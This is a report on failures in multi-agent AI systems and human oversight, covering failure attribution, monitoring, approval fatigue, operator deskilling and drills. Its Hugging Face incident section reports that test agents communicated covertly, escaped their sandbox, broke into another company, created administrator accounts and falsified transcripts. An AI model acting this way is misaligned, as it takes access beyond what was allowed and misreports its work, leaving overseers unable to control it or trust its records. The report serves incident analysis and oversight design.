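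| Task verification | Checks are missing or wrong | Incorrect verification | A reviewer passes the order because the sum is right |

The categories suggest checking the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the point where the group declares its work finished. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that checking every part cannot replace checking the whole system, because parts that each work as designed can still interact badly.

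*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not remove all these failures. They compared agents to organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. The café example partly supports them. A better model might have read "gal" correctly, but nobody had told the planner to check what it received. Their records come from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show how many of these failures remain with 2026 models.

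Experts developed the MAST taxonomy, but a language model did much of the labelling, so the counts of each failure type depend partly on how the model classified failures. The systems studied had a shared workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) instead examines agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise in that setting, while others become more serious, such as a task's scope changing when one agent delegates it to another.

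### Which agent, and which step

After a failure, an operator wants to know which agent to correct and where its work went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset, Who&When, for testing whether language models can identify both. It labels 184 failures from 127 systems with the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred.

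Their definition imagines correcting one mistake and letting the rest of the run follow from it. If *Z* is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, a mistake is decisive when

*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest gets the blame. In the café example, that is the researcher's message at 09:03. But the blamed step may not be the best one to fix. The order would also have been correct if the planner had opened the data sheet at 09:04, and requiring the planner to do so would catch the researcher's other mistakes too.

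People find labelling these failures slow and uncertain. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on it, or nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues asked language models to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. They gave the models the whole record at once, gave it one step at a time, or repeatedly asked which half contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents, the best step score was 8.8%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

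Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports these results on the same dataset with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5:

| Method | Step, generated systems | Agent, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| One step at a time | 42.4% | 54.4% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
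| With an influence graph | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The scores for Magentic-One probably matter more to a company, since most of the other systems were teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for a single question. Even the best method in the table missed the decisive step in Magentic-One's runs about seven times in ten. *CatchBench* (2026) also found that current models miss the decisive step in about half of failed runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 45.2%, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50%.

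Some of these misses may be reasonable answers. *DeFA* (2026) uses a newer version of the dataset in which some failures have several acceptable explanations. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores a ranking of steps instead of a single choice, because people can disagree about which step was responsible. An operator could use such a ranking as a shortlist. *CatchBench* tested a program that ranks steps by features of the run and needs no language model. The program put the decisive step in its top three about ten percentage points more often than a ranking by position alone.

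Like the language models that investigate cloud outages, these models have an advantage over an operator on shift because they are given a run already known to have failed.

### Detecting failures while agents work

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for software that monitors agents as they act, flags anomalies, and either halts the work or refers it to a person. Its authors come from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper proposes stronger detection when an agent's actions have high stakes, are hard to reverse, or draw on a wide range of tools and memory. Payments, deletions and sent messages are harder to undo than work in a test environment.

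By these measures, the café's purchasing agent needs the closest monitoring because it spends money. A designer who rated each agent separately might leave the research agent almost unmonitored because it only reads web pages, even though its mistake determined the size of the order. Monitoring should therefore depend on how an agent's output will be used, so that a figure that will set a payment is checked before the purchasing agent receives it.

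Partnership on AI recommends detecting failures before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. At the cafés, software could check whether the order is unusually large, whether the purchasing agent is contacting an approved supplier, and whether the data sheet and the plan use the same unit. Xing and Lin also want the agents monitored as a group, for example for resource use and departures from the plan, with a signal that can override individual agents.

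Partnership on AI warns that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, and that poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. Its case for detecting failures draws on experience in other safety-critical industries. A company still has to test whether its own monitors catch agents' mistakes early enough to act on them.

### What an approval is worth

Many companies rely on a person to approve what an agent is about to do. Ahmed and colleagues warn that as the volume of AI output grows, people may begin to approve it passively, a form of automation bias.

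Suppose the café chain's buyer receives 200 requests a day. Reading each for ten seconds would take 33 minutes, but checking the sources behind each one for three minutes would take ten hours. The buyer doesn't have time for that, so most approvals would show only that the request looked normal. If the agents asked only about orders above £5,000 or more than twice last year's quantity, there might be six requests a day, and the buyer could check the sources for all of them in 18 minutes.

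The wording matters too. The buyer at 09:06 might have read:

"Approve 6,000 filters at £10 each? Requirement confirmed. Three quotes compared."

A better request would include the evidence against it:

"Do you approve the order of 6,000 filters for £60,000? Last year's figure was 1,550. The plan assumes 300 litres per filter, but the data sheet gives 300 gallons. The order cannot be cancelled after dispatch."

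The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of oversight. If two of 200 requests are wrong, a careful buyer approves 99% and a buyer who never reads them approves 100%, a difference that a manager could easily miss. The number of interruptions is also ambiguous, because a person who rarely stops an agent may be satisfied with its work or may have stopped watching. Someone who has turned approvals off but follows the work and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise an agent better than someone who clicks "yes" to every request.

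Companies can learn more from how long people spend on each request, whether they open the evidence, and how many wrong requests they reject. For example, a company should follow up when someone approves a £60,000 order in four seconds.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report.

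| Date | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to a security test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone or something has gained administrator access to an internal service, and take the service offline |
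| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion but does not know whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its security software uses language models to sort alerts, and several signals together pointed to a compromise, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company then used AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused the work because the records contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model running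 on its own machines. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. OpenAI had approached Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies discovered the connection when they compared evidence. Login credentials that OpenAI found in its investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, and Hugging Face's findings included the name of an OpenAI server.

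Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on the earlier signs. The alert of 27 June reached people two weeks before the intrusion, and they correctly traced it to the test but decided to let the test continue. What the team had seen in May would have given them a reason to stop it, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Better detection alone would not have corrected either problem.

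Responders began containing the incident within hours on 20 July. They stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and cut off network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible. On 29 July, they found another version still in use and shut that down too. A company that may need to stop its agents therefore needs a list of every place they run. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

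The record of the incident was too large for people to read unaided. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which would take 97 hours to read at five seconds each. There were also about 1,300 long transcripts of agents' work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined this record in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

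Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. A company should still store its activity records where its agents cannot reach them, and compare those records with what other systems received.

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are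 expected to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, the test would continue unless staff had a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That would leave ample time for a response that takes an hour, but OpenAI tuned the monitoring it used for its reviews after learning what the agents had done. Catching a known incident also doesn't show how many harmless tests the software would interrupt. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's detection, response or planned changes, so the evidence that the monitoring would have given this warning comes only from OpenAI.

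## Training operators and testing the whole arrangement

A company can stage a failure and time the response to learn whether its monitors, alarms and operators would stop a real cascade. Operators also need the practice, because the better their automation works, the less they get on ordinary shifts.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Those include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, unable to tell whether a swing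 in the readings comes from the fault or from the last correction. Yet operators usually take over because the process is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than in normal running.

Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. The first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, experience that later operators would not have. Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant, but an operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

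Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation may need the largest training budget, since its operators almost never have to intervene.

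### What pilots forget

Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements of skill loss, but researchers have since tested pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Most stayed close to the assigned course and altitude without the autopilot or the display that normally shows them which way to steer, although only two ever practised flying this way.

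The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one pilot finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that normally report such failures.

| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Altimeter lagged | Heading indicator was off | All airspeed readings were false |
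|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from their altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each failure, but many still followed the faulty instrument. All five who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. Operators face a similar problem when two screens disagree during a cascading failure, so these results are more worrying for control rooms than a loss of steering skill would be.

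These results don't prove that automation caused the weakness, because nobody tested the same pilots before they began using it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, but that is only a correlation. The researchers also told each pilot's copilot not to point out problems, so a real crew might have done better.

Steering skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. This is compatible with the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average distance from the correct path. Pilots seem to steer less precisely well before their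 steering becomes unsafe.

Pilots may not notice that their skills have declined. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills* describes 30 airline pilots who believed they were still highly skilled but flew all five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence. A company therefore can't find out whether its operators are ready by asking them.

### The colonoscopy study and its critics

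The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

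This observational study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time and it included no comparable centres without AI. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be chance, since an unusually high figure tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

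Another of their figures is a reason for caution. When doctors used the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first. The difference was not statistically significant. Poorer searching habits could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without the AI, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

The study also cannot show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention, because they were still using AI on other days. An operator who has become less attentive might recover on hearing that the software is down, but one who has lost the skill would not.

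In a letter with the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that clinicians may practise one part of their job less because they have shifted attention to others, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed to work without AI. They recommended regular work with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń's team described its work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

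Later studies have been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the AI, but afterwards their rate did not differ significantly from where it had started. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. However, the experienced doctors' results are also compatible with a modest loss, to roughly 23%.

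Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' performance in examinations without AI did not decline, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed this but noted that people who had developed the software took part in the research. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raised the concern that the software may have drawn doctors' attention to trivial growths, since they had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it.

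Together, the medical studies show that lasting skill loss is possible but not inevitable. They may understate the danger for operators, because the doctors kept examining patients throughout, while a control-room operator may go years without diagnosing a cascade. Before installing diagnostic software, a company should time its operators' unaided diagnoses so that it has a baseline for measuring any later loss of skill.

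### Five ways to test people and tools together

Testing operators together with the working alarm software checks both whether the alarm will appear and whether they will understand it. Testing the software alone or running a classroom exercise would leave one of these unchecked.

| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator session | Operators handle a cascade on a realistic copy of their screens | Weak diagnosis, confusing displays | Include faults that the operators have not rehearsed |
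| Fault injection | Engineers deliberately stop, slow or corrupt one component | Unknown dependencies, protection that doesn't work | Start small, with a tested way to undo the fault |
| Unannounced alarm | A test signal passes through the normal alarm system | Whether anyone responds, and how quickly | Tell the operator immediately afterwards that it was a test |
| Loss of monitoring | Engineers freeze or switch off the main display | Whether operators notice, and what else they can use | Keep a second team watching the real system |
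| Running without automation | Operators work without a tool for a set period | Lost skills, missing readings, too few staff | Agree in advance when to turn it back on |

Running without automation for an hour tests whether the current shift can take over, while a full day also tests the handover to the next shift and whether there are enough people to keep going. Too few people was a severe problem when Colonial Pipeline ran some of its lines by hand. Safety devices that act faster than a person can should stay on throughout.

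Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Engineers can avoid much of this loss of trust by planting the fault in the equipment that the computer monitors. If they need to test how operators handle wrong advice from the computer, a simulator is a better place to do it.

Operators should know that unannounced tests happen, but not when. This knowledge may lead them to dismiss a real emergency as a drill. In a similar case at OpenAI in June 2026, staff let a security test continue despite an alert. Every drill therefore needs written limits, a code word that means "this is real", and a rule that staff treat anything outside the limits as real.

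### A drill for the shop

The invented shop's engineers could rehearse the morning when slow payments caused retries and overloaded the database. They would build a full copy of the shop with simulated customers, install the faulty release, and assume that the automatic cap on retries had failed. They estimate that the real shop would start losing paid orders after 30 minutes, so the failure would have to be contained before then. The on-call engineer would know only that a drill was planned for this month. One observer would control the fault, and another would record the times without helping.

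All times run from the first measurable slowdown, and the team fixes the limits before the drill:

| Step | The clock stops when | Limit | First drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone reports that customers cannot log in or pay | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Locate | The incident record names the release and gives evidence for it | 25 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Contain | The database has received fewer than 900 lookups a second for two minutes | 20 minutes | 27 minutes |
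| Restore | Test purchases have succeeded for ten minutes and the queue is empty | 60 minutes | 52 minutes |

The engineer has less time to contain the overload than to locate its source, because they may refuse some payments before knowing the cause. The drill also counts as a failure if anyone makes the overload worse, for instance by adding checkout servers.

In this example the team fails because it took 27 minutes and its limit was 20. The engineer found the faulty release in 14 minutes but spent nine minutes looking for a manager who could approve turning customers away. The shop would have lost no orders, since the team finished within 30 minutes, but the team chose the 20-minute limit to leave a margin for a bad night. Relaxing the limit after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of the test.

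The next drill should differ, or it will mostly measure how well the engineer remembers the last one. The observers could produce the same symptoms with a failing disk. In another drill, they could freeze the main display after five minutes and time how long the engineer takes to say that the readings are old. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators went nearly an hour and a half without learning that their alarms had stopped. The observers could also score noticing the problem separately from what the engineer does next, since most of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study who noticed the altimeter problem still left their assigned altitude.

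### How little a few successes prove

Suppose a team completes 30 drills without missing a failure. If its true chance of missing one is *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of a perfect record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰

If *p* is 10%, a team has a 4.2% chance, or about one in 24, of a perfect record over 30 drills. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of a perfect record is 5%. For 30 drills, that limit is 9.5%, so a perfect record does not rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%.

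| Drills without a miss | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If there are no misses in more than about 20 drills, three divided by the number of drills approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate. One miss in 30 drills raises that limit from 10% to about 15%.

At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years and 299 take almost 25, by which time the staff and the software will have changed. Drills are also rarely independent. Thirty repetitions of one scenario with the same crew provide little evidence about another crew or a different fault, and even a varied set of drills provides no evidence about failures that nobody thought to include.

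Companies should therefore use drills mainly to find weaknesses, and record more than whether staff passed. If staff pass four drills in 19 minutes each against a limit of 20, a count of successes would hide how close they came to failing. Software can test its own part far more often. Sending a harmless false reading every minute tests the shop's alarm software more than 40,000 times a month, so staff can save their drills for the decisions that only people make.

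### Does practice carry over to real failures?

Evidence on drills is more limited than their popularity suggests. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. These seven did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The groups were small, and the researchers suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. They also cite a 1999 study of a PC-based flight trainer as good evidence that simulators can maintain this kind of skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results also support frequent practice, but the practice they compared was ordinary flying, and short-haul and long-haul pilots may differ in other ways.

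Both experiments also measured performance in a test, not in an emergency.

Most of the evidence for fault injection consists of accounts from companies that use it. Facebook credited its drills with helping it restore service safely in 2021, but it had never rehearsed losing the network between its data centres, which is what failed. Such accounts can show how a drill helped on one occasion, but not what would have happened without it. Realistic conditions also matter, as Microsoft found when its load tests missed the defect behind its 2026 email outage.

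Aviation practitioners are doubtful about relying on simulators. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists over-reliance on simulator training among the causes of declining manual skills, along with restrictive company policies and pilots' fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. These findings come from survey opinions and field observation, not measurements of skill, but the fear of monitoring also matters for drills. If a slow time can harm an operator's career, operators will avoid drills or quietly warn one another about them. Drill times should go to the people who can change the tools and procedures, not into staff appraisals.

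A company with many on-call teams could collect better evidence by staggering its training. It would choose half the teams at random to begin drills in January, and the rest would begin in July. In late June, every team would face the same unannounced fault, which no drill had covered. If the trained teams contained it sooner, this would be evidence that the drills had helped them handle an unfamiliar fault.

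### Reviewing an incident without hindsight

People who know how an incident ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A reviewer who works backwards from the outage will find a warning that looks obvious and conclude that the operator ignored it.

To avoid this, the review should reconstruct what the operator saw, in the order they saw it. Its leader interviews the people involved separately, before they have read a timeline, and asks what they saw, what they thought it meant and what they expected next. The team then replays the screens as they were at each decision, including stale readings and alarms unrelated to the fault. Someone who doesn't know the outcome can watch the replay and say what they would have done. If they make the same choice, the cause is probably the display or the procedure rather than the operator's carelessness.

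The team should also count how often the supposed warning appeared when nothing went wrong. Suppose retries in the shop exceeded 30% of lookups on the morning of the outage, but also on 39 other mornings that year when no outage followed. An engineer who ignored the sign would have been behaving reasonably, and an alarm set at that level would have been false 39 times out of 40.

Successful responses deserve the same treatment. Otherwise, an operator who skipped a check and got lucky can earn praise for a decision that would have drawn blame if the outcome had been bad.

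A review that ends with "staff should be more careful" leaves the next operator with the same screen, the same permissions and the same number of colleagues. Each finding needs a change, a person responsible for it, a date and a test. After its failed drill, the shop's list might include these:

| Finding | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the retries until minute 11 | Alarm: sound when retries exceed half of all lookups for two minutes | Replay last year's data and count the false alarms |
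| Approval to refuse payments took nine minutes | Control: let the on-call engineer refuse up to half of payments without asking | Repeat the drill at 3 a.m. with every manager unreachable |
| Only one of six engineers knew how to refuse them | Staffing: put two trained people on every rota | Give the next drill to an engineer who missed the first |

The review should stay open until each change has passed its test. If a new alarm goes off falsely three times a week in testing, the team has to change the threshold or find a better signal before it sends the alarm to the engineer's phone.
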